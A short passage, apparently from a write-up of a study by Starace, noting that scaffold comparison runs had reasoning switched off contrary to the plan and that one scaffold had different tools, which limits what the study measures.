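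Starace reported both versions and disclosed that the runs had reasoning switched off, although the original plan was to leave it on. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two. The study therefore doesn't measure how scaffolds affect models that reason in writing, and the different tools may explain part of the gap.
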